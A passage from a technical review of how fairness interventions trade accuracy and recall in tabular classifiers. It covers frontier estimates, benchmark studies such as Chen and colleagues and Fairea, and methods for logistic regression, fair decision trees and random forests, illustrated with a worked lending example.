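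3. Apply the thresholds to the other part. The error is the average of 1 − q over accepted people and q over refused people. A group's recall is the sum of q over its accepted members divided by the sum over all its members.
4. Change m and repeat, halving the search interval each time, until the gap is as small as desired.

The search interval is finite. For demographic parity, m never has to exceed the larger group's share (0.6 for the lender), because at that value the rule refuses everyone in A and accepts everyone in B.

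Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values when the soft labels are exact and vary smoothly. The guarantee is loose for samples of ordinary size. To estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second part of the data alone, though the estimates may well be much closer in practice. The number needed in the first part grows with m², so a stricter fairness requirement takes more data. The guarantee covers only values of m fixed in advance, so it doesn't yet cover the halving search, which picks each m after looking at the data.

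They tested the method on simulated data with exactly known probabilities, on photographs whose soft labels averaged many people's labels, and on Adult, with soft labels from a logistic regression. They compared the estimated curve with four existing methods. Exp-Grad trains a classifier under fairness constraints, OxonFair tunes thresholds on validation data, Fairret adds a fairness penalty to training, and MIFPO calculates a frontier directly from scores. Over five runs, the estimated curve had lower error than Exp-Grad, OxonFair and Fairret at the same gap, and it varied least between runs. Even without a fairness requirement, many of the methods had error above the lowest possible level. Part of the accuracy they appear to lose to fairness is therefore ordinary model error, so comparing a fair model with the theoretical optimum overstates the loss due to fairness.

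MIFPO was the exception. Its curve was almost always below the new estimate under demographic parity, the only criterion it handles. Sharma and colleagues argue that MIFPO optimises a different quantity, a sample-dependent lower bound that possibly no real classifier can reach. That would explain the result and make MIFPO a poor benchmark, because every algorithm would seem to fall far short of it.

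The curve for Adult deserves more caution than the one for simulated data because its soft labels are a model's estimates, and the method calculates error from them without checking recorded outcomes. If a logistic regression gives 0.9 to people whose label is positive only 70% of the time, the method counts a 10% error rate for them when the real rate is 30%, which makes the curve look too good. A logistic regression can also miss patterns that a random forest would find, and a forest could then beat the supposed optimum. The curve shows the best achievable results only if the estimated probabilities are right, so anyone who uses it as a benchmark should first check how well the soft labels match observed frequencies in each group.

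## Benchmark experiments on accuracy and recall before and after an intervention

The theorems give the smallest loss that any method could achieve. Real interventions often cause larger losses, and some fail to narrow the gap at all. In benchmark experiments, researchers train a baseline model on part of a public dataset, apply an intervention, and compare the two versions on the held-out rows. The usual reference point is the study by Chen and colleagues, whose design later work has largely copied.

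### Seventeen interventions on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues used five datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank and MEPS) and made a separate task for each protected characteristic, so Adult with sex and Adult with race count as two of the eight tasks. They trained seven baseline models for each task: a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine (which separates the two classes by the widest margin) and four neural networks. They then applied 17 interventions, some of which are versions of the same method tuned to different fairness measures. One intervention does not run on Bank or MEPS, which leaves 938 combinations of intervention, task and model. They ran each combination 50 times, each with a new random split of 70% training rows and 30% test rows.

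A change counted as significant if a statistical test comparing the 50 runs with the intervention to the 50 without it gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Significant change | Share of the 938 combinations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell | 66% |
| Performance fell (average of 11 measures, including accuracy) | 53% |
| Gap in selection rates narrowed | 59% |
| Gap in recall narrowed | 52% |
| Average of the recall and false positive gaps narrowed | 50% |
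| Gap in error rates narrowed | 24% |
| Gap narrowed (average of the four fairness measures) | 46% |

The interventions lowered accuracy more often than they narrowed any of the gaps. In 25% of individual runs, performance and fairness both got worse. The theorems do not account for these runs, because the loss of accuracy came with no gain in fairness.

These percentages measure only how often performance fell. Chen and colleagues also measured the size of each change relative to the variation between runs. On average, 42% of combinations had a "large" fall, meaning at least 0.8 standard deviations. Such a fall can still be a small number of points. If the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is half a point, a fall of 0.4 points counts as large.

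Reweighing significantly lowered performance in 27% of scenarios (a scenario being one performance measure on one task and model), and by a large amount in 10%. Learned fair representations, a method that replaces each person's columns with new ones that obscure the group, lowered it by a large amount in 89%. It also narrowed the gaps most often, in 71% of scenarios. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since reweighing leaves every column and label unchanged while learned representations discard information. Reweighing ranked 4th of the 17 interventions at preserving accuracy and learned representations ranked 14th, but they tied for 9th at preserving recall of the favourable class.

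No intervention gave the best trade-off in every scenario. Optimized pre-processing, which edits columns and labels according to learned probabilities, was best in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the characteristic, but in none on Adult or German Credit. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training rows and then tunes the model for performance and fairness together, was best most often overall, but in only 30% of scenarios. Tuning an intervention to one fairness measure could also worsen another. A version of reject option classification that aims for equal selection rates worsened both accuracy and the selection rate gap in 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average of the recall and false positive gaps in 22.6%.

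### Accuracy as a guide to recall

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the change in one performance measure predicts the change in another. They ranked the 938 combinations by each change and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. For accuracy and recall of the favourable class it was −0.052, which is not significantly different from zero. Knowing how much an intervention changed accuracy is therefore almost no help in predicting how it changed recall.

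Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity. Across the 938 combinations, the changes in recall and specificity had a rank correlation of −0.888. Interventions that accept more people raise recall and lower specificity, and the effects on accuracy partly cancel. How far they cancel depends on the base rate. On the Bank data, where 12.7% of labels are positive, a 1.5-point fall in specificity offsets a ten-point gain in recall. On German Credit, where 70% are positive, it takes a 23-point fall.

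The choice of measure can therefore change how methods rank. A version of reject option classification that aims for equal recall ranked 2nd of 17 on macro-averaged recall (the average of the two classes' recall, also called balanced accuracy) but 11th on plain accuracy.

A more recent result on Adult, with sex as the characteristic, shows that recall can change a lot while accuracy barely drops. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) tests a method that tunes correlations in the training data. With logistic regression, accuracy fell from 82% to 81%, women's recall doubled from 18% to 36%, and the recall gap shrank from 27 points to 2. Those figures imply that men's recall fell from about 45% to between 34% and 38%. Roughly six out of seven high earners in Adult are men, so overall recall must have fallen by something like 4 to 7 points. An abstract could truthfully report only the one-point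 loss of accuracy, only the doubling of women's recall, or only the substantial fall in overall recall.

### Models from Kaggle, and gaps that close because nobody is refused

Unlike Chen and colleagues, who trained their own baselines, Biswas and Rajan (2020) tested models written by practitioners in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*. They collected 40 highly rated models from Kaggle, a site where data scientists publish code and compete on shared datasets. There were eight models for each of five datasets: Adult, German Credit, Bank, a set of home loan applications and the Titanic passenger list. They applied seven interventions to every model, averaged ten runs, and reported accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) before and after the intervention that reduced bias most.

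In 21 of the 40 models, the intervention was on the outputs, and accuracy fell in all 21. Biswas and Rajan report an average fall of 7.49%, but the accuracies they print for those models give an average fall of 12.9 points. Part of the discrepancy may come from a logistic regression on the Adult dataset. They describe a loss of 26.1% in the text, but in their table 26.1% is the accuracy after the intervention, down from 84.5%.

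Reweighing was the most effective intervention for seven models, and none of them lost more than 0.4 points of accuracy. However, the gap in recall was the same to three decimal places before and after reweighing in all seven. If reweighing had changed which people the models accepted, the gap would probably have changed in at least one of them. These results are therefore weak evidence that reweighing helped anyone.

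On German Credit, adversarial debiasing ranked first for six of the eight models, and Biswas and Rajan describe it as effective there without a loss of performance. For five of the six, however, the gaps in selection rate, recall and false positive rate were exactly zero, and the results match those of a model that classifies everyone as a good risk. Such a model has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to its accuracy a, so its F1 is 2a / (1 + a). One of the five had an accuracy of 70.9%, which gives an F1 of 0.83, and its reported F1 is 0.829. The other four also fit the formula. On Bank, a debiased support vector machine had the opposite problem and found almost none of the clients who took a deposit. Its F1 dropped from 0.175 to 0.002, while its accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 87.3%.

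### Fairea: a naive line to beat

If an intervention can close a gap by making the model useless, it has to be compared with a method that does so on purpose. Max Hort and colleagues built such a method, Fairea, in 2021, and Chen and colleagues used it to judge their 17 interventions. Fairea works in three steps.

1. Take the baseline model's decisions, pick 10% of them at random and replace them with the majority class, whatever the person's data. Record the performance and the fairness gap. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, where everyone gets the same answer and the gap is zero. Joining the points gives a line that shows how much performance a mindless method gives up for each reduction in the gap.
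2. Plot the real intervention on the same chart and see which of five regions it falls in.
3. If it beats the line, measure the area between the point and the line. A larger area means a better trade-off.

The five regions are:

- win-win, where performance rises and the gap narrows;
- good trade-off, where performance falls and the gap narrows, but the point is above the naive line;
- poor trade-off, the same but below the line;
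- inverted trade-off, where performance rises and the gap widens;
- lose-lose, where performance falls and the gap widens.

Most of the lender's 1,000 applicants are unqualified, so Fairea replaces decisions with refusals. On average over many random draws, accuracy, recall and the recall gap fall linearly as more decisions are replaced.

| Share of decisions replaced | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
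| Accuracy | 82.0% | 80.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Recall, A and B | 75% and 50% | 67.5% and 45% | 37.5% and 25% | 0% and 0% |
| Recall gap (points) | 25 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The naive line reaches a zero gap at 68% accuracy. Both of the lender's interventions reach it at 80%, 12 points above the line, so both count as good trade-offs under Fairea and have identical areas. Yet Intervention 1 raises overall recall, while Intervention 2 cuts it by almost 19 points. If the lender measures the gap in selection rates instead, Intervention 2 scores better under Fairea despite the harm to recall, because it leaves a smaller difference (8.3 points against 10) and has a larger area (about 48 squared points against 37).

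Replacing accuracy with balanced accuracy separates the two interventions. Intervention 1 scores slightly above the baseline and moves into the win-win region, while Intervention 2 scores lower and remains a good trade-off. Recall itself cannot be used, because when it is measured on the majority class, replacing decisions with that class both raises recall and narrows the gap between groups, so there is no trade-off line to draw. Chen and colleagues therefore applied Fairea only to five measures that cover both classes. Fairea also fails for the gap in error rates, because giving everyone the same answer does not close that gap when base rates differ between groups.

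Reweighing did best on this test, with 77% of its runs in the win-win or good region, though 12% were lose-lose. Another method randomly changes outputs to equalize error rates while keeping scores calibrated. The version of it that weights both kinds of error reached those two regions in only 13% of runs and was lose-lose in 68%.

Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, applied Fairea to six interventions on 16 of the Kaggle models. On average, 13% of cases were win-win, 41% good, 28% poor, 11% lose-lose and 7% inverted. The share that was poor (below the line) or lose-lose was 24% on Adult and 53% on Bank. Some of that contrast arises because the line's slope depends on how far the baseline beats the constant answer, which is 14 points for the lender but about 0.2 points for the Kaggle support vector machine on Bank. Where the line is nearly flat, an intervention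 that closes the whole gap while losing one point of accuracy is classed as poor, though the same result would look excellent for the lender.

### Which group gains and which loses

The lender's two interventions show that totals can hide which group gains and which loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured each group's selection rate and recall on the same five datasets. They tested eight interventions on 32 tasks with one protected characteristic and 12 with two. They used logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, with 20 runs each.

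Across 256 combinations of an intervention with a single-characteristic task on tabular data, recall in the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 142 and fell in 11. In the advantaged group, it fell in 130 and rose in 19. Selection rates moved the same way, rising in 164 combinations for the disadvantaged group and falling in 133 for the advantaged group. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. Earlier work on images and text had instead found levelling down, in which fairness methods made every group worse off.

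The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for seven of the eight interventions. Three of the methods are newer: LTDD removes the biased part of each column, MAAT combines a model trained for performance with one trained for fairness, and FairMask replaces the recorded group with one predicted from the other columns.

| | Selection rate, advantaged | Selection rate, disadvantaged | Recall, advantaged | Recall, disadvantaged |
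|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline average | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighing | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| Fair-SMOTE | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
| LTDD | −3.3 | +3.1 | −4.4 | +4.4 |
| MAAT | −2.5 | +3.1 | −4.3 | +3.5 |
| FairMask | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

The trade-off in recall between groups is only roughly "zero-sum". Fair-SMOTE raised the disadvantaged group's recall by more than twice as many points as it lowered the advantaged group's. With equalized odds post-processing, the gain was a little over half the loss. A point of recall also represents a different number of people in each group. Men have about six-sevenths of the positive labels in Adult, so if Fair-SMOTE's average changes applied to men and women there, overall recall would fall by about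 1.9 points despite the large gain for women.

Fair-SMOTE illustrates why the pattern varies. It creates synthetic rows until every combination of group and label is equally common, then removes ambiguous rows. For the lender, with 240 qualified and 360 unqualified people in A and 80 and 320 in B, it would bring all four counts up to 360 before the removal step. The base rate in both groups would then be 50%, compared with 32% under reweighing. A model trained on half positive labels accepts more qualified and unqualified people in both groups, which helps explain why Fair-SMOTE raised selection rates for the advantaged group too in 8 of the 32 tasks. Averages also hide the worst cases, such as a task in which Fair-SMOTE cut the advantaged group's recall from 53.9% to 18.2%. In the original study, Chen and colleagues found that Fair-SMOTE was among the three interventions that most often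 lowered performance.

Gains in recall came with more mistaken acceptances. Reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate from 22.9% to 26.7% on average, and equalized odds post-processing raised it to 28.7%. Chen, Li and colleagues count a false positive as a benefit to the person accepted, but a lender would count it as a bad loan, and so might a borrower who defaults.

Across all eight interventions, larger reductions in the gap went with larger gains for the disadvantaged group and larger losses for the advantaged one. Two characteristics together define four groups, such as white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. The least favoured group gained recall in 43 of 84 combinations and lost it in 4, while the most favoured lost it in 39 and gained it in 16. Recall for the second most favoured group showed no clear direction, rising in 19 combinations and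 falling in 23. Comparing only men with women, or white with non-white people, would not show this group separately.

It is less certain why tabular models behave differently from image models. Chen, Li and colleagues cite a suggestion that image models fit the fairness constraint almost perfectly on training data but fail to satisfy it on new images. Their tabular models had an average training error of 9%, and each group's gains and losses on the training rows matched those on the test rows. These results fit the explanation but do not rule out others, such as the smaller number of columns in tables.

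### Applying an intervention to one group only

Because the advantaged group bears most of the losses, Chen, Li and colleagues tried using the decisions of the eighth intervention, MirrorFair, for the disadvantaged group and keeping the baseline's decisions for everyone else. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with counterfactual values, then combines their predictions.

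Compared with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 single-characteristic tasks, accuracy was tied in 28, better in 2 and worse in 2. The advantaged group's recall was higher in 16 tasks and lower in 1, while the disadvantaged group's recall was unchanged in 31. Precision was worse in 6 tasks and better in none. Among the fairness measures, the selection gap was wider in 16 tasks and narrower in 1, and the recall gap was wider in 7 and narrower in 2. The gaps widened because the advantaged group no longer did worse, not because the disadvantaged group lost anything, and a measure based only on differences cannot distinguish this from real harm.

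The accuracy comparison is with MirrorFair, not the baseline model, so a tie does not mean that accuracy matched its level before any intervention.

They also tried a cruder version that lowers only the disadvantaged group's threshold, so that its selection rate matches the advantaged group's. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks. The threshold formulas predict this, since the most accurate way to equalize selection rates is to move both groups' thresholds.

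Helping one group without rejecting more of the other requires more acceptances overall. The single-group version of MirrorFair raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points over the baseline, compared with 2.3 points for the ordinary version. Intervention 1 has the same form and raises the lender's number of loans from 300 to 360, which the lender may be able to afford. If the lender can make only 300 loans, each extra acceptance in B means a refusal in A, whatever the method. Benchmark datasets have no such limit, so they show these interventions under the most favourable conditions.

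### Ordinary engineering steps as interventions

*Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) tests whether routine steps in building a model can replace specialised fairness methods, which many teams never use. These "fairness-aware practices" include duplicating rows of the rarer class, dropping rows of the more common one, filling in missing values, keeping only the most informative columns, rescaling columns, penalising complex models and adding noise to the inputs, which the paper calls mutation testing. The researchers ran 5,940 classification, regression and clustering experiments on COMPAS, Adult, Bank, German Credit and a dataset on crime in US communities, and repeated each configuration 20 times.

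Adding noise narrowed the gaps most consistently. For random forests on COMPAS with race as the characteristic, it brought the average of the recall and false positive gaps to 7.2 points, while every other practice with a reported result left it at 15 points or more. The same team had judged adding noise one of the less effective practices in an earlier study, *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025), based on 45 random forest experiments without repeats. Noise may well narrow gaps the way Fairea's random replacements do, by making the model less informative about everyone. Accuracy and recall figures for each group would settle whether it does.

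To weigh performance against fairness, the team divided one change by the other:

cost-effectiveness = (performance before − performance after) / (gap after − gap before)

They read values between −1 and 1 as a balanced trade. The ratio is hard to interpret, as they partly acknowledge when they warn against using it alone. For the lender's recall gap, with accuracy as the performance measure, both interventions score 2 / (0 − 25) = −0.08, but so would an intervention that raised accuracy by 2 points and widened the gap by 25. With overall recall as the performance measure, Intervention 1 scores +0.25 and Intervention 2 scores −0.75, so Intervention 2 still counts as balanced even though it cuts recall by almost 19 points.

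When the gap barely changes, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes extreme. Duplicating rows for a boosted tree model on Adult, with race as the characteristic, gave a ratio of −158.8. Dropping rows for logistic regression on German Credit gave 0.3 for age and −14.7 for gender. The published tables average the ratio over accuracy, precision, recall and F1 and over three fairness measures, so they do not show how any practice affected recall. The study is good evidence that the effect of these steps depends heavily on the dataset and the characteristic, but it tells us little about how much they reduce performance.

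### Limits of the benchmark evidence

The studies are not fully independent, because they share datasets. All the large comparisons described here use Adult, German Credit and Bank, and most use COMPAS. The 938 combinations in the main study come from five datasets, and 714 of them come from three that Chen and colleagues each split into two tasks with the same rows. Agreement between studies may therefore reflect the peculiarities of a few datasets. Adult is the clearest example, since its $50,000 income cut-off keeps accuracy losses small.

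Another limit is that Chen and colleagues trained their logistic regressions, support vector machines and random forests with the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. An untuned baseline is not the best model available, so the measured drop reflects both the intervention and the settings. Nguyen and colleagues built a tool that searches over model settings for a good balance of accuracy and bias. It repaired 60 of their 64 cases, while no existing intervention repaired more than 44. Some of the accuracy that other methods lose is therefore avoidable, although part of the tool's advantage may come from tuning alone.

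The metric used for tuning also matters. Biswas and Rajan compared two random forests for German Credit, one tuned for recall and the other for precision, and found the recall-tuned model much less biased by sex. Its accuracy of 68.7% and F1 of 0.814 again match those of a model that accepts everyone, which is the easiest way to maximise recall.

Benchmark experiments also don't test deployed systems. Chen and colleagues wanted to test real decision-making software but could not, because its owners rarely release code or data, for privacy and legal reasons. The public datasets date from as far back as 1973, and every score in these experiments measures agreement with the labels recorded at the time.

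## How the cost differs between logistic regression, decision trees and random forests

Most of the benchmark results above are averages over several types of model. Each type turns a row into a score differently, so an intervention in training has to change the weights in logistic regression, the splits and leaves in a decision tree, or a few hundred trees at once in a random forest. This affects how a model loses accuracy, but the size of the loss is harder to compare because the baseline models also differ in accuracy, often by more points than the interventions take away.

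### Logistic regression: changing the loss

Ordinary training finds the weights with the smallest loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the recorded labels. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, set out two ways to add fairness. Under a penalty, training minimises

loss + λ × unfairness

where a larger λ gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap. Under a constraint, training minimises the loss alone but considers only weights whose unfairness stays below a chosen tolerance. In the prejudice remover, the unfairness term measures how closely the predictions depend on the group.

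Raftopoulos, Fazakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review and Benchmarking of Fairness-Aware Variants of Machine Learning Models*, describe a constraint that several later methods build on. It limits the covariance between group membership and z, the weighted sum behind the score. With two groups, the covariance is

s_A × s_B × (average z in A − average z in B)

so the constraint limits the gap in average z.

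Logistic regression applies the same weights to every applicant, which limits how training can close a gap between groups. Suppose the lender's applicants from A earn $10,000 more on average than those from B and have 0.25 fewer missed payments. With the weights from the earlier example (0.05 per thousand dollars and −0.8 per missed payment), average z is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 higher in A. If these are the only two columns, training can close the gap only by setting both weights to zero, which gives everyone the same score, or by giving one weight the wrong sign. For example, changing the income weight to −0.02 and leaving the other weight alone would close the gap, but the lender would then give people lower scores for earning more. Real tables have more columns, which allow less drastic solutions, but each change to a weight still moves scores in both groups.

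A model that may use the group column can close the gap more easily, by putting a weight of −0.7 on membership of A and leaving the other weights unchanged. An applicant from A then needs a score above 0.67, measured before that weight is added, while the threshold for B stays at 0.5. The constrained model is therefore an ordinary logistic regression with a different threshold for each group.

Two groups can have the same average z but different selection rates. If half of A's applicants have z = 1, the other half have z = −1, and everyone in B has z = 0, both averages are 0, but the lender accepts half of A and nobody from B.

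Exponentiated gradient (Exp-Grad in the frontier comparison above) works with any type of classifier. It alternates between fitting a classifier that minimises errors plus a penalty for each fairness violation, and raising the penalty wherever the gap exceeds the tolerance. It produces a set of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision, so two applicants with identical data can get different decisions.

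### Decision trees: choosing splits

Debiasing can change how a decision tree chooses its splits or how it labels its leaves. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) traces group-aware splitting back to 2010. This method gives each candidate split two scores, one for how well it separates the labels and one for how well it separates the groups.

*Fair Forests* (Raff, Sylvester and Mills, 2018) subtracts the second score from the first. Both scores use impurity, a measure of how mixed a set of rows is. For two classes, impurity is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. It is 1 for an even mix and 0 when all rows belong to one class. A split's gain is the impurity before it minus the average impurity after it, weighted by the number of rows on each side. The lender's 1,000 applicants have a label impurity of 0.870 and a group impurity of 0.960. Each of the two available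 splits puts 500 applicants on each side.

| Split | Qualified, on each side | From group A, on each side | Label gain | Group gain | Label gain − group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $30,000 | 240 and 80 | 400 and 200 | 0.102 | 0.160 | −0.058 |
| No missed payments | 230 and 90 | 300 and 300 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |

An ordinary tree splits on income, while the fair tree splits on missed payments, which separate the labels slightly less well. If every informative column separates the groups at least as well as it separates the labels, no split has a positive gain. A program that requires one then stops immediately, and the tree predicts the same label for everyone.

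*Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) sets a stricter condition, requiring the same mix of groups at every node. If every leaf of the lender's tree is 60% A and 40% B, the tree satisfies demographic parity no matter how the leaves are labelled. But few useful splits meet this condition, and the paper lists degenerate trees as an unsolved problem.

In their 2010 work, Kamiran, Calders and Mykola Pechenizkiy also tried two other splitting rules, one that divides the label gain by the group gain and one that adds them. According to Raftopoulos and colleagues, adding them gave the best results when combined with relabelling the leaves, even though it rewards splits that separate the groups. *FAHT* (2019), which builds fair trees for streams of data, notes that the 2010 splitting rules reduced discrimination little without relabelling.

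### Decision trees: relabelling leaves

Relabelling keeps the finished tree's splits and switches some leaves from refuse to accept, or the reverse. Suppose the baseline tree refuses everyone in two leaves, each containing 40 applicants from B. In the first leaf, 18 applicants are qualified, so refusing all 40 is right 22 times and accepting them is right 18 times, and the switch loses 4 correct decisions. In the second, only 8 are qualified, so the switch loses 32 − 8 = 24. Either switch raises B's selection rate by 10 points (40 of 400 applicants), so the lender should relabel the first leaf before the second.

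That switch narrows the lender's selection gap from 25 points to 15 and lowers accuracy from 82.0% to 81.6%. B's recall rises from 50% to 72.5%, and overall recall from 68.75% to 74.4%. Relabelling the other leaf as well narrows the gap to 5 points but lowers accuracy to 79.2%. B's recall then reaches 82.5%, above A's 75%, even though a selection gap remains.

The leaves' scores are 18/40 = 0.45 and 8/40 = 0.20. Relabelling the leaves in that order has the same effect as lowering B's threshold below 0.45 and then below 0.20. The formula in the mathematical section gives losses of 40 × (1 − 2 × 0.45) = 4 and 40 × (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 24.

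However, a leaf has to be relabelled as a whole, which makes the best choice harder to find. Suppose a third refused leaf holds 60 applicants from B, of whom 14 are qualified. Relabelling it loses 32 correct decisions and narrows the gap by 15 points. That is 2.1 decisions lost per point, compared with 2.4 for the leaf with 8 qualified people. The usual procedure, which *Fairness-Aware Process Mining* (2019) describes, ranks leaves by how much discrimination each removes per unit of lost accuracy and relabels them in that order until the gap is small enough. If the lender wants a gap of 10 points or less, this procedure relabels the 18-in-40 leaf and then the 60-person leaf, losing 36 correct decisions. Relabelling both 40-person leaves also meets the target and loses 28. Finding the best set is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit in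 a limited space.

Relabelling a leaf that contains both groups does less to narrow the gap. For example, relabelling a leaf with 24 people from A and 16 from B raises both selection rates by 4 points and leaves the gap unchanged. Adding the group gain helped in 2010 because it produces leaves that belong mostly to one group, and relabelling those changes the gap most.

Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests*, solve the problem by first dividing every leaf by group. Their tool then searches for a set of leaves to relabel that keeps the ratio of selection rates above a limit such as 0.8, and divides leaves further if no set works. The tool is designed to change as few decisions as possible, which is not the same as losing as little accuracy as possible. It treats relabelling either of the two 40-person leaves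 as equally good, although relabelling one loses six times as many correct decisions as relabelling the other. Dividing the leaves also makes the tree's decisions depend on each applicant's group.

Other researchers search over whole trees instead of choosing one split at a time. These optimal fair trees maximise accuracy subject to a limit on the gap, usually among trees of limited depth. The review by Raftopoulos and colleagues gives the following losses for several training-stage methods.

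| Model | Change to training | Accuracy loss | Datasets include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Limit on the covariance between group and z | 1–5% | Adult, Bank |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus a limit for equalized odds | 5–7% | Adult, COMPAS |
| Tree | Splits ranked by label gain and several fairness measures | 0.5–2% | 14 datasets, including Adult and German Credit |
| Tree | Splits that balance ranking quality against demographic parity | 2–4% | Adult, Bank |
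| Tree | Search over whole trees with a fairness penalty | 1–3% | Adult, COMPAS |
| Tree | Search over whole trees with a fairness constraint | up to 4.2% | Several |

These ranges are weak evidence that trees lose less than logistic regression, because each method's designers chose their own baseline, datasets and fairness measure, and the methods close the gap by different amounts.

### Random forests and the Fair Forests results

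A forest applies the same split rule in every tree and averages the scores. If each tree gives the two groups equal average scores, the forest does too, but as with logistic regression, the shares above the threshold can still differ. Relabelling leaves is less effective in a forest than in a single tree. Raising one leaf's score from 0.45 to 1 in one of 300 trees adds only about 0.002 to an applicant's forest score, so the lender would have to relabel leaves in many trees or adjust the averaged score. Adjusting the averaged score for each group amounts to setting group-specific thresholds.

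Raff and colleagues published an early test of fair splitting in forests. They compared their results with logistic regression results copied from a 2013 paper, which used German Credit, Adult and a health dataset for predicting a hospital stay. In the table, the first figure is accuracy without the fairness method and the second is accuracy with it.

| | German Credit | Adult | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
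| Logistic regression | 67.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 67.6% | 75.5% → 72.1% |
| Decision tree | 68.9% → 69.9% | 83.6% → 75.1% | 84.0% → 84.7% |
| Random forest | 69.7% → 70.0% | 85.0% → 75.3% | 84.7% → 84.7% |

Fair logistic regression lost accuracy on all three datasets, while the tree method gained accuracy on two and lost a lot on Adult. Raff and colleagues concluded that fair trees are more robust, but warned against expecting them to improve accuracy in general.

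A less favourable explanation is that the fair forest gives everyone the majority answer. Its accuracy is 70.0% on German Credit and 75.3% on Adult, almost exactly what a model would get by doing that. Its gap between groups is zero on all three datasets, and so is its inconsistency, a measure of how often similar people get different predictions. Raff and colleagues also protected every column of German Credit in turn, from age to housing, and accuracy was 70.0% each time, which would be unlikely if the forest still used the columns. The small gains on German Credit therefore probably come from a weak model defaulting to the majority answer. On Adult, the same behaviour would mean that the forest identified no high earners, so its recall would be zero.

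The logistic regression baseline is also weak. Its 67.9% accuracy on Adult is about seven points below what always predicting the majority class would achieve, and more than ten points below what other researchers got with the same type of model. The 2013 researchers had chosen its settings to maximise accuracy minus discrimination, rather than accuracy alone.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

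Raftopoulos and colleagues ran twelve fair algorithms on seven datasets with default settings and ten-fold cross-validation. On German Credit, logistic regression with exponentiated gradient had the highest accuracy of the twelve at 74.9%, just ahead of the prejudice remover at 74.4% and a fair random forest at 74.2%. On Adult, accuracy was 85.0% for the prejudice remover and 24.0% for a fair decision tree.

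That last figure does not fit the 2–4% loss that the same review reports for this tree method. The smaller class makes up 23.9% of the Adult data, so the tree must have predicted that class for nearly everyone. On the Titanic data, its accuracy was 38.5%, almost the same as the survivors' 38.4% share. Reversing every prediction would raise the tree's accuracy on Adult to 76%. The likely cause is a default setting or a misplaced threshold, so the result is not evidence that fair trees are inaccurate.

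AdaFair, which combines many small trees, had zero fairness gaps on Adult, Bank and German Credit, with accuracies of 76.1%, 88.7% and 70.0%. A model that always predicted the larger class would get the same results. Raftopoulos and colleagues nonetheless call AdaFair promising for lending and hiring. Their list of algorithms also contains no unmodified models, so the study doesn't show how much the fairness methods reduce accuracy.

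Angelozzi and Arcolezi include baselines in their tests of eight interventions on logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a program for boosted trees (trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). They mainly study differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a published result. They trained models on both original data and synthetic data that satisfies such a limit, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

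Logistic regression stood out on Adult. Without an intervention, it had fairly high accuracy but low recall, because it marked few people as high earners. Several interventions lowered its accuracy and raised its recall, and the apparent loss largely disappeared when the researchers measured F1 instead. A model that starts with low recall can gain a lot of it from any intervention that accepts more people. As an invented example, suppose a model on Adult, where 24.8% of labels are positive, has a recall of 40% and a specificity of 95%. Its accuracy is 81.4% and its F1 is 0.52. If an intervention raises recall to 50% and lowers specificity to 90%, accuracy drops to 80.1%, but F1 rises to 0.55.

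For random forests, changing the outputs substantially narrowed the gaps between groups with little change in accuracy. The ranking of interventions was much the same for all three types of model. Changing the outputs generally worked best, changing the data narrowed gaps at a larger loss in predictive performance, and changing the training preserved accuracy but narrowed gaps less. On a score that weights predictive performance and the size of the gap equally, output interventions did better than data interventions in 73% of paired comparisons, and better than training interventions in 79%. These comparisons cover only gaps in recall and selection rate. On average, the interventions widened the gap in accuracy between groups by two points.

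The comparison between model types is less even because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned logistic regression, which performed poorly at its defaults, but left the random forest and XGBoost untuned. They also dropped the capital gains and losses columns from Adult, which can weaken every baseline.

### Separating the intervention from the model underneath

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether more elaborate methods beat group-specific thresholds. They identified two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers had compared methods built on different base models, and they had compared thresholds that close the gap between groups with methods that only narrow it.

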